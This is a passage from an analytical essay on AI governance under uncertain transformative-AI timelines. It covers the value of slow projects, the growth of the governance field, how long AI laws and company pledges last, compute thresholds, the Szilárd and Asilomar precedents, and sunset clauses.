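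His example is writing another book. He estimates that it takes about five years to plan a book, write it, publish it and wait for it to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving in that time. If the book is worthless in that case and keeps its full value otherwise, its expected value falls by only 20%. He had previously thought there was no time for another book, but now thinks he overrated that argument.

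The size of the reduction depends on the forecast. Ord read Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution as giving a 28% chance of arrival during the current American presidential term and a 35% chance during the next. A project that produces its benefits at the end of the next term, in January 2033, would then keep only 37% of its value.

Quick projects can also come too late, so the comparison depends on how much more likely a slow project is to be late. Suppose there is a 30% chance that transformative AI arrives before a slow project takes effect, and a 10% chance that it arrives before a quick one does. The slow project then keeps 70% of its value and the quick one 90%, so the slow one is better if it would do more than 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, times as much good when both are in time. On Kokotajlo's figures, a project that takes effect by January 2033 would have to do 0.72/0.37, or 1.95, times as much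 good as one that takes effect by January 2029. If transformative AI is decades away, both projects will be in time, and the slow one is better if it does any more good at all.

Ord says it isn't uncommon for someone's best option to be several times better than their second best. If he is right, a factor of 1.29 is easy to reach. But he also thinks AI safety and governance are more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work today more valuable. If that doubled the value of the quick project, the slow one would have to be worth 2.57 times as much. Overall, Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time.

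Ord's evidence that slow projects can be so valuable is Giving What We Can, which he and William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined in seventeen years, which means membership has grown from the two founders by an average of about 65% a year. However, Ord chose the example because it succeeded. Many organisations never grow, and a fair estimate of the value of founding one has to include those that fail to grow.

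In July 2026 Ord told Wiblin that his median was still 2038, and rejected blanket advice to choose only projects that produce results within a year or two. He wants people to specialise, with some preparing for early arrival and others for late arrival. One of his examples is building a European alternative to American AI companies, which would be pointless with two years left but could be the most important project of all with ten. Specialising seems right for a field of hundreds of people, but a small government office can't divide itself up that way. It may do better with work that is useful in either case, such as learning to handle incident reports.

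### Has the field grown as Ord expected?

The growth of AI governance since about 2015 is one test of Ord's hopes for recruitment. In 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in California, did almost all work on AI safety. Together they spent $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Spending in the field roughly doubled in 2015 and again in 2016, to about $6.6 million. But spending on strategy, the closest category to governance in these figures, grew by only about 20% in 2016, probably because there was no clear way to train people in it. The article suggested creating a PhD or master's programme. These figures exclude near-term AI policy.

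Later counts show much faster growth. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that non-technical AI safety work, which includes policy, governance and advocacy, grew from about 100 full-time-equivalent staff in 2022 to about 500 in 2025. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 to over 300 in the same period. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that governance funding rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, more than doubling each year on average.

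Single grants are now large by comparison. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list of grants, includes about $3 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI and $5.4 million for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. Funders' totals, which are not for governance alone, are growing too. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview, another funder, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total.

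The staff numbers are rough. The person who compiled them found organisations with the help of an AI research tool and estimated staff from their websites. A commenter from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed for the centre worked on anything specific to transformative AI. Others thought the count missed many academics and Chinese groups.

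Six of the 45 organisations in the non-technical table existed by the end of 2015, which implies growth of about 22% a year over the following decade. That is probably too high, because the table lists only organisations that survived. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts growth at about 30% a year, but it also finds that a straight line fits the data well, meaning that the field added similar numbers each year. If recruits bring in more recruits, the number added each year should rise. It did rise around 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT.

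This timing makes it hard to credit the field's early recruiters with all of the growth. Organisations founded in 2023 or later employ 195 of the 489 staff in the table, and 85 of them work in three government offices, in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Governments would probably have set up some offices like these after ChatGPT regardless of what a few researchers did in 2015. The early field may have helped them do it sooner and with better staff, but that is a smaller contribution than creating the offices.

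Ten years of growth at 22% multiplies a field by about 7, and at 30% by about 14. Ord's factor of ten lies between them, but these growth rates support it as an estimate of early work's effect only if the people already in the field caused each year's growth. If their efforts account for 10 percentage points a year and events such as ChatGPT account for the rest, early work multiplied the field by only 2.6 in ten years. The evidence supports Ord's prediction that the field would grow quickly much better than it supports his claim about how much an early hour contributes.

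### How growth fails

Growth also has to stop eventually, and on a long timeline it almost certainly stops before transformative AI arrives. A field of 500 people in 2025 that grew 30% a year would have about 350,000 by 2050. Suppose instead that it levels off at 5,000, which it would reach in about nine years. A recruitment drive that makes the field 10% larger today gets it there about four months sooner. The field has 5,000 people in 2050 with or without the drive, so the only gain is the extra work done in between. Ord recognises that growth ends in a plateau, and suggests treating growth in that case as a form of self-improvement, like that of an organisation that learns to raise $1 million a year instead of $10,000. If transformative AI arrives in 2050, raising the field's eventual size or the quality of its work therefore matters more than reaching that size quickly.

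Fast growth can also change what a movement values, as Ord warned in 2014. Work on foundations and strategy made up 67% of the events that *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records for 2005–2013 but only 6% for 2024–2026. The amount of this work may still have grown, since the field is so much larger. But this work includes much of what Ord calls course setting, and a large field that does little course setting could go in the wrong direction for years. New recruits may also have joined because they expected transformative AI by 2030, and some may leave if it doesn't come by then.

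Others leave for AI companies. AI Impacts reports that in 2016 several key researchers moved from nonprofits and universities to Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Moving could raise the recorded cost of a researcher about tenfold, so spending on safety could rise even if the amount of work didn't, though the article acknowledges that a researcher might also be ten times as valuable at DeepMind. Someone who works on governance inside a company may get it to make better commitments, but can no longer criticise it as freely. Gaining this influence is also a poor way to prepare for 2050, because it depends on the company still being important then. Ord thinks the leading AI companies could well be different ones by 2035.

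Finally, organisations can close or change direction. In 2017 AI Impacts warned that several grants would run out together in 2018, including those that supported the Future of Humanity Institute. The Institute survived that but closed in 2024. MIRI's technical research ended the same year, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists MIRI as an advocacy organisation. If a donor had funded either one in 2014 to do technical research until 2040, that research would have ended after ten years. Some of the Institute's people have continued its work elsewhere. Ord, for example, now works on much the same questions at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative.

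## Whether early laws, commitments and institutions last

Laws, promises and organisations can all end before transformative AI arrives. The factor s, or persistence, in the sum at the start is how much of their effect lasts until then.

Both the chance that the measure stops working and the chance that somebody else would achieve the same thing later reduce s. Suppose campaigners get a testing law passed in 2027, and it has a 90% chance of still working in 2050. If they had failed, there would have been a 60% chance of a similar law by then. Their effort raises the chance from 60% to 90%, so s is 0.3 rather than 0.9.

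### How laws persist

Political scientists often explain the survival of laws by path dependence. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), Paul Pierson uses the term for processes in which each step makes another step in the same direction more likely, because leaving the path becomes harder. Economists call this increasing returns.

He illustrates this with an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Once the urn holds 500 balls of each colour, one more red ball raises the chance only from 50% to 50.05%. The mix eventually settles at a ratio nobody can predict. If AI law develops this way, a small success in 2027 could matter more than a large one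 in 2045.

Pierson gives several reasons why politics might resemble the urn. People adapt to a law by learning skills and forming organisations that depend on it. A law requiring testing would create testing firms and give officials a reason to defend it, and companies that had paid to comply might want their competitors to keep paying too. Organisations are also easier to keep going than to start. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on American associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least fifty years. These are the most successful associations, so their record is weak evidence about how long a typical advocacy group lasts.

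Repeal is also difficult, which protects mistaken rules as much as good ones. Supporters of repeal have to find time in the legislature and build a majority, and lawmakers often make this harder on purpose because they expect their rivals to take office. The disadvantages of a change are usually felt at once, while the benefits may come after the next election. Pierson quotes Ronald Reagan's budget director, who in 1981 didn't want to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

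Economists have found a gap in the argument that constituencies make laws last. If farmers can organise well enough to defend a subsidy, they could presumably have won it anyway, in which case the earlier law made no difference. The argument works better for groups that exist largely because of the law. There would be far fewer AI auditors, for example, if no law required audits.

### How laws lapse

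Laws can lose their effect in four main ways. A legislature can repeal them, a government can stop enforcing them, technology can make them obsolete, or a higher level of government can override them, which lawyers call pre-emption.

Within a year, the US executive both loosened and tightened its controls on chip exports to China without repealing them. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and the department did not address this loophole until November 2026. Some members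 of Congress now want a permanent statutory ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, which would leave future administrations less room to change the controls.

Rules can become obsolete without anyone changing them. Several American proposals cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. If developers learned to build equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, many of those models would fall outside the rules.

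### Evidence from close votes

Counting old laws that are still in force doesn't measure s, because a popular law would probably have passed eventually anyway. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff avoided this problem by studying close referendums in American states. Whether a proposal gets 50.5% or 49.5% of the vote is largely luck, so proposals just above and just below the threshold should be similar in other ways. If more of the proposals that narrowly passed are in force decades later, it is probably because they passed. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

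Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 state policies that came within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold in referendums since 1900. After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. Many of the policies that failed were passed within the next few years or decades, and then the gap between the two groups levelled off. He estimates that the effect has a half-life of about fifty years, equivalent to losing 1.4% a year.

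The 40-point difference is the effect of winning a vote that was going to take place anyway. Freitas-Groff estimates that a successful campaign has a larger effect, around 60 points, if nobody else is pursuing the policy. But in his simulations the effect of passing a policy with more than 55% support is about a quarter smaller after a century, because such policies are more likely to pass later. The same may be true of AI rules with broad public support.

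Charities had typically assumed that a policy success was worth about five extra years of the policy. Freitas-Groff thinks the real figure is more than ten times higher. One critic replied that charities may choose a short period to allow for other problems, such as a policy that stays in force but stops mattering. If so, anyone who replaces five years with a hundred would have to allow for those problems separately.

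His explanation for the persistence differs from Pierson's. He finds no evidence that policies build their own support or that people change their minds after a vote. Instead, interest in the subject fades and few people try to reopen it. Policies that affected many people or had a lot of news coverage before the vote persisted less. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidates. This is a reason to expect less persistence from AI laws, at least from famous ones, and an obscure reporting duty may outlast a well-known ban.

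The study has other limits as a guide to AI law. It examines referendums, in which voters accept or reject a fixed proposal, whereas legislatures bargain. Freitas-Groff's smaller sample of congressional legislation showed broadly similar persistence, but bills that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form. He has too few cases in any one policy area to say whether technology regulation is different. He also thinks technological change may be more likely than political change to make a policy irrelevant, and AI changes faster than most of what American states have regulated since 1900.

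A second study of close votes found that many defeats are soon reversed. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) covers 1,640 local referendums on buying or preserving open land, held between 1988 and 2012. Places where a referendum narrowly failed went on to pass 0.28 more referendums in the next five years than places where one narrowly passed. If each of those later successes fully made up for the first defeat, the advantage of winning would shrink by about 6% a year. The actual rate is probably lower, because places that lost at first never caught up in total funding. The 6% figure is still well above Freitas-Groff's average of 1.4%, though the effect he measured also shrinks fastest in the early years.

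### Federal programmes and agencies

Research on federal programmes shows what happens to a measure after it passes, but not what would have happened without it. William Howell and Christopher Berry examined all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. They found that many were cut, altered or ended, and that this happened at a higher rate when control of Congress changed parties.

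An interview published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, gives figures from related research by Berry, Howell and Barry Burden. In each of its first ten years, a programme has a 4–5% chance of being changed or ended, so 60–66% of programmes get through the decade unaltered. Only about 1% are ended each year, and about 15% end within twenty years. These figures are second-hand, and a change can strengthen a programme as well as weaken it, but they suggest that a law is much more likely to survive in some form than to keep its original content.

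Governments also close agencies, and *Confronting the Myth of Agency Immortality* points out that earlier research may have underestimated how often, because it looked only at agencies inside cabinet departments. The risk of closure may not simply fall with age. In the model in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, politicians close an agency only after they have had time to learn about it, so the risk is fairly low at first and then rises. If that is right, government AI offices founded in 2023 and 2024 may only now be entering the years when they are most likely to be closed.

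### Executive orders and company promises since 2023

The oldest recent AI measures are only about three years old, so they can show how quickly some fail but not how many will last until 2050.

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, in January 2025. An executive order is legally binding, but a president can revoke it without a vote in Congress.

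Two things outlasted the order. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute to do some of the order's work, and the new administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations also survived. It appears in a federal bill and in a failed 2026 Utah bill, both described in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bills' drafters may have taken the number from state legislation and not directly from the order, but its survival looks like path dependence. Once enough people know a definition, reusing it is easier than negotiating a new one, even if it is no longer a good one.

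Company promises are even easier to withdraw. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic therefore gave up the pledge under competitive pressure, when a pause would hurt a company most.

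The practice of publishing safety policies has lasted better than that pledge. Several companies had published them voluntarily, and California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But a company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains why. The law would therefore not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pledge, because it did not require what Anthropic had pledged.

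### Statutes since 2024

The main changes to AI statutes have come after they passed but before their duties took effect. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, then postponed its start date and replaced it before it took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed the replacement, which relies mainly on notifying people and, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, removes "many important safety and testing requirements" (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

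The European Union's AI Act was due to impose duties on many high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, on 2 August 2026. An amending law known as the Omnibus took effect on 27 July and moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028. The sixteen-month delay hardly matters if transformative AI arrives in 2050, provided that the duties do eventually begin, but they will have had no effect if it arrives in the middle of 2027. A delay also gives opponents more time to ask for further delays.

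New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI safety, in December 2025 after legislators agreed to narrow it. It takes effect in January 2027. An Illinois law on discrimination by AI in hiring took effect in January 2026. Illinois's 2008 law on biometric data, which covers the face scans used in facial recognition, has a longer record. It still allows people to sue companies that collect their data without consent, but the legislature weakened it in 2024 by sharply reducing the damages that companies could owe.

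### Federal pre-emption

The greatest threat to the state laws has come from the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Supporters of pre-emption tried again. In December 2025 an executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

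None of these measures is a statute, and EPIC argues that neither the president nor an agency can override state law without one. The measures may still have influenced the states. Colorado rewrote its act while facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, before any court had ruled. The White House called a Republican's frontier AI bill "unfixable" in a letter to the Utah Senate's majority leader, and the bill died in the Senate. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back in the coming session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

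Congress could settle whether state AI laws last, but its proposals have changed quickly. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the frontier laws that California and New York have passed. In November, after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed turning this ban into a "floor" that would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes.

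By early December 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, and no federal statute had broadly overridden state AI laws. A strict state law might have little effect under one version of a federal bill but could last for decades under another version, written four months and one election apart. People campaigning for state laws therefore have good reason to care about the wording of federal bills, even if the state law itself looks secure.

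### How much survives until arrival

Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving in 4 years, a 40% chance of arriving in 14 years and a 35% chance of arriving in 34 years. These numbers are invented, but they are about as broad as Ord recommends. If a measure loses the same share r of its remaining effect every year, the share that can be expected to survive until arrival is

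0.25 × (1 − r)^4 + 0.40 × (1 − r)^14 + 0.35 × (1 − r)^34

The table gives the results for three rates of loss.

| Yearly loss | Left after 4 years | Left after 14 years | Left after 34 years | Expected share at arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 95% | 82% | 62% | 78% |
| 5% | 81% | 49% | 17% | 46% |
| 20% | 41% | 4% | 0.05% | 12% |

If a measure's expected effect shrinks by 20% a year, about 85% of the expected surviving effect comes from the case in which transformative AI arrives in four years. People who work on measures that fade this quickly are in practice preparing for early arrival, whatever timeline they expect. If transformative AI arrives late, such work can still be worthwhile, but only for the good it does before then.

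The 1.4% rate comes from state referendums and is probably too optimistic for AI law. A loss of about 5% a year seems plausible for a statute with a regulator, a budget and duties already in force, since that is roughly the rate at which young federal programmes change or end. This estimate may be too high, because many changes leave most of a programme intact, or too low, because AI rules can also become obsolete. A statute that has not yet taken effect is less secure, as Colorado's AI statute showed.

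Executive orders and promises by single companies plausibly lose about 20% of their effect a year. At that rate, half the effect is gone in 3.1 years, close to the 2.8-year half-life of influence used in one model of philanthropic spending. A promise would have a 42% chance of ending within 29 months, as Anthropic's did, compared with 12% at a loss of 5% a year. But Biden's order and Anthropic's promise are well known partly because they ended. A proper estimate would need a list of all such measures, including little-known promises that companies have kept.

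Government institutes could be near either rate. An office with its own statute and budget has some of the protection of a law, while one set up by a minister can lose its purpose as soon as the minister changes. The American institute kept its staff in government by accepting a new name and mission, so an institute that survives may preserve only part of what its founders wanted.

The constant rates in the table probably understate how much survives in the long run. In the referendum study, the effect faded more slowly after the first few decades, and federal programmes are most vulnerable in their first ten years. If a law loses 5% of its remaining effect each year for ten years and 1% a year after that, 47% is left after 34 years, compared with 17% at a constant 5%. The expected share left when transformative AI arrives rises from 46% to 60%.

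Uncertainty about the rate has a similar effect. Suppose a law loses either 5% a year or 20% a year of its remaining value, and the two rates are equally likely. After 34 years, about 17% of the value would be left at the lower rate and almost none at the higher rate, for an average of about 9%. Using the average rate of 12.5% would give only about 1%, which is too low. Nearly all the expected value on a long timeline comes from the possibility that the law is durable.

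This makes defending young laws more attractive. If campaigners could halve the rate at which a law loses its effect during its first decade, from 5% to 2.5% a year, 78% of the effect would remain after ten years instead of 60%. The law would then do about 30% more good whenever transformative AI arrived after that. Monitoring budgets and amendments for ten years is tedious, and donors may prefer to fund a new bill, but defending an existing law could be the cheaper way to have a working one in 2050.

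## The risk of writing rules before the technology is understood

A law that lasts until 2050 also preserves whatever lawmakers misunderstood about the technology when they wrote it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why such misunderstandings are hard to avoid. A technology is easy to change at first, but people know too little about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

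His example is the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the trouble with leaded petrol or air pollution. Today the problems are obvious, but so much else depends on cars that changing them is slow and expensive.

The philosopher Marvin Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, explains that Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct. People should be able to discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and any damage should be small and soon repaired. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list the warning signs he looked for in technologies such as nuclear power and the space shuttle: long lead times, very large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised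 infrastructure. He accepted that flexibility is expensive, because it often means giving up economies of scale.

Croy objects that nobody can tell early on how much flexibility is worth having. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not estimate the cost of monitoring it either. Collingridge's advice therefore needs some of the forecasting he had ruled out, and Croy concludes only that a few of the options under development should be easy to correct. The objection is weaker for laws than for machines. Someone drafting an AI bill knows from experience with other laws that an agency can usually change a regulation faster than a legislature can change a statute, whatever AI looks like in 2050. But Croy is right that the drafter can't know how much protection to give up for that flexibility.

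### What a lasting mistake costs

A long timeline makes the dilemma worse because AI will change more before transformative AI arrives, so a rule written today is more likely to be wrong by then. A bad rule may also stay in place for a long time. In the study of close referendums, policies persisted largely because people lost interest in the subject, which can happen with bad rules too.

Suppose a law passed in 2026 has a 45% chance of being well designed for transformative AI in 2050. At full strength, it would do 10 units of good if well designed and 10 units of harm if not. If the law loses 5% of its force each year in either case, 29% is left after 24 years and its expected value is about −0.3. Defending the law so that it loses only 2.5% a year lowers the expected value to about −0.5. But if people notice mistakes often enough that a harmful law loses 10% a year while a good one still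 loses 5%, the expected value rises to about +0.9. In this example, having bad rules fade faster than good ones matters more than having rules last.

### Training-compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations and also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with very fast networking, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Running at full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

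Regulators wanted to identify the most capable models without defining capability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives the usual reasons for counting the operations used in training instead. Training a leading model takes an enormous number of operations, the number is fairly objective, and regulators can step in early, without waiting for a finished model and then agreeing on how to test it.

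Since then, the EU threshold has become a worse guide because it now catches models that are no longer exceptional. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months, although it was based on the technology of 2023. Duties intended for a few companies at the frontier would then apply to many others.

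A threshold based on training computation can also miss dangerous models. Developers can distill a large model by training a small one to imitate it, and the small model keeps much of the large one's ability. They can also use more computation at run time by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in one that does more at run time. The second model would fall below both the EU and American thresholds. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, but neither rule counted run-time computation.

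*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests scoring a model by adding the logarithm of its training computation to the logarithm of its run-time computation, with a weight on each. With equal weights, a model trained with a tenth of the computation would get the same score if it used ten times as much at run time. This score would be difficult to use in a rule because a developer knows the training total when training ends, but customers may decide much later how long the model should work on a problem. A regulator would have to guess the most run-time computation that anyone will use, or else regulate the customers.

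*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. The higher threshold would exempt many of the models that no longer need the extra duties, but it would also miss more of the efficient models. The Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold, which helps only if its staff notice them in time.

On paper, the EU's rule is easy to correct, as Collingridge wanted. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law, without taking the whole Act back through Parliament. In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had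 asked for an update and the Commission had not committed to one. *Beyond Training* still gave the threshold as 10^25 in September. The Act sets no formula for updating it, so it changes only if officials decide to change it. The delay has mattered more since 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

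It is unclear what the new limit on training computation should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set a cap that nobody would be allowed to exceed. The caps run from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold range. Some of the difference reflects how cautious the proposals' authors are, but a legislature that chose one of these numbers today could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

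If transformative AI is decades away, any fixed computation threshold will fail. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every two years. An ability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would then take about 10^21 in 2050, so a threshold of 10^25 would be about ten thousand times too high to cover it. The office that administers the threshold could still be useful if it had updated the number many times by then. A crude threshold may be a reasonable way to start such an office, since a law without one would have to cover every developer or let officials decide case by case which developers to regulate.

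### Szilárd and nuclear secrecy

Katja Grace, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), looked for historical cases of people preparing for a new technology's dangers well in advance. One was Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany for Britain. In 1934 he filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction, more than four years before anyone discovered fission and eleven years before the first atomic bomb. He asked the British authorities to keep it secret. The War Office refused, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in February 1936, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016).

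The patent achieved very little. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian told Grace that Szilárd hoped it would persuade the British to fund research, but it didn't. If they had paid for his experiments, he would have started with iridium, fifteen places from uranium in the periodic table, because he didn't know that fission existed. He had foreseen the danger but not the mechanism, and someone writing AI rules today for 2050 could easily do the same.

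Szilárd's years of thinking about the problem were more useful than the patent. When news of fission came in early 1939, he saw at once that it might produce a chain reaction, and he set up an experiment to check. He also persuaded American, British and Danish physicists not to publish on the subject. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused, and his paper led several countries to start nuclear weapons programmes, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's study. MIRI thinks Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German programme somewhat, though that programme ended up far behind the American one for other reasons.

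Szilárd is best known for the letter he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. It led to a government committee on uranium, but Wellerstein doubts that it affected when the United States built the bomb. He thinks a similar committee would probably have appeared anyway, and he credits the later acceleration to a British report that reached American science administrators in 1941. A donor who had paid for the letter would have been wrong to credit it with the whole Manhattan Project.

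AI Impacts considers the patent a reasonably good parallel to early work on AI risk, because the danger was new, most scientists were uninterested and there was little chance to learn by trial and error. But only a few physicists had to keep quiet in 1939, and one refusal still broke the arrangement. AI companies are larger, compete for customers and sell products that outsiders can study. Ord (2022) recommends using the bomb's history as a source of hints about dangers and strategies, since the same technology might not develop the same way twice.

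Szilárd's informal censorship became a system of review at physics journals, then civilian government secrecy, and then military secrecy. Many of the secrets became permanent, although Wellerstein says that even the military planners expected most of the secrecy to end shortly after the war.

Many scientists thought this did harm. Critics argued that secrecy would only slightly delay another country's bomb but would badly hurt American science, which depended on open communication. Vannevar Bush, who had led the government's wartime research, told President Truman in September 1945 that the United States could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. That autumn, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had worked on radar but never on the bomb tried to work out its technical details. They started from the government's published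 account, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, and by early 1946 they had compiled their notes into a book.

Other evidence supports the secrecy. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that spying probably gave the Soviet Union its bomb a little sooner, and that even a small gain may have mattered strategically. If so, keeping information from the Soviet Union was worth something. Some contemporaries thought that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had let the government publish too much, because a rival could save time just by knowing the general outline of the American programme. The historian Michael Gordin, quoted in the same paper, considered these critics "more right than wrong".

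The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can measure the research that secrecy prevented, though each side may be right about different years. Most of the benefit against the Soviet Union came before it tested its first bomb in 1949, while the harm to science continued afterwards. The wartime system was much better at adding secrets than at removing them. Some secrets could still have helped other countries, which is a reason to review them one at a time rather than release them all on a fixed date.

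### The Asilomar conference

In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA used with *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the new DNA into living bacteria but stopped after another scientist warned him about it. New methods made such experiments far easier in 1973, and in July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired asked scientists everywhere to suspend the riskiest ones. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that everyone complied. In February 1975 biologists, lawyers and journalists met at Asilomar in California, ended the moratorium and agreed on safety guidelines. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, made its own version a condition of its grants, and companies followed the rules voluntarily.

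The dangers that worried the scientists turned out to be almost non-existent. Grace points out that this doesn't make them wrong to act, since a small chance of a catastrophe can justify precautions. It is unclear how well the guidelines would have worked if the danger had been real, because the weakened bacteria that were supposed to die outside the laboratory were hardier than people believed. But the guidelines did improve general laboratory safety at a time when many newcomers to the field had never learned to handle microorganisms.

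Asilomar is a weaker example of acting early than it looks. Grace found almost no evidence that the participants were preparing for dangers more than fifteen years away, and David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled little discussion of anything even five years off. They were regulating experiments that people could already do. The situation did resemble AI in that the risk was new, complicated and hard to learn about safely. However, leading biologists organised the response themselves, their field was small, and one funder could make most researchers comply. Martin Rees, the astronomer, suspects that commercial pressure would make such a consensus harder to reach today.

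Asilomar is more useful as an example of rules that people could correct. The participants expected to revise the guidelines often, and a standing NIH committee relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. By 2015 the guidelines placed few constraints on research. Nuclear secrecy had no comparable process for loosening. But biologists wanted the Asilomar guidelines relaxed, so the case doesn't show whether the committee could have tightened them against its own profession's wishes if the research had proved more dangerous than expected. AI regulators may often need to tighten their rules.

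### Rules that people can correct

Legislators can follow Collingridge's advice in several ways. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that the conflict between knowledge and control is more severe for some risks than others, so no single method will suit every AI law.

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A law passed in 2027 that needs renewal every five years would face four votes before 2050. If a good law has an 80% chance of winning each vote, it has a 41% chance of surviving all four. If a bad law has a 40% chance each time, it has only about a 3% chance. The clause would then remove nearly all the bad laws, but also 59% of the good ones. If good and bad laws each had an 80% chance at every vote, it would remove both at the same rate, leaving fewer laws but no higher a proportion of good ones. The clause also fails to separate good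 laws from bad if legislators renew everything without review or are too divided to renew anything. Companies may also postpone spending on compliance when they think a law is about to expire.

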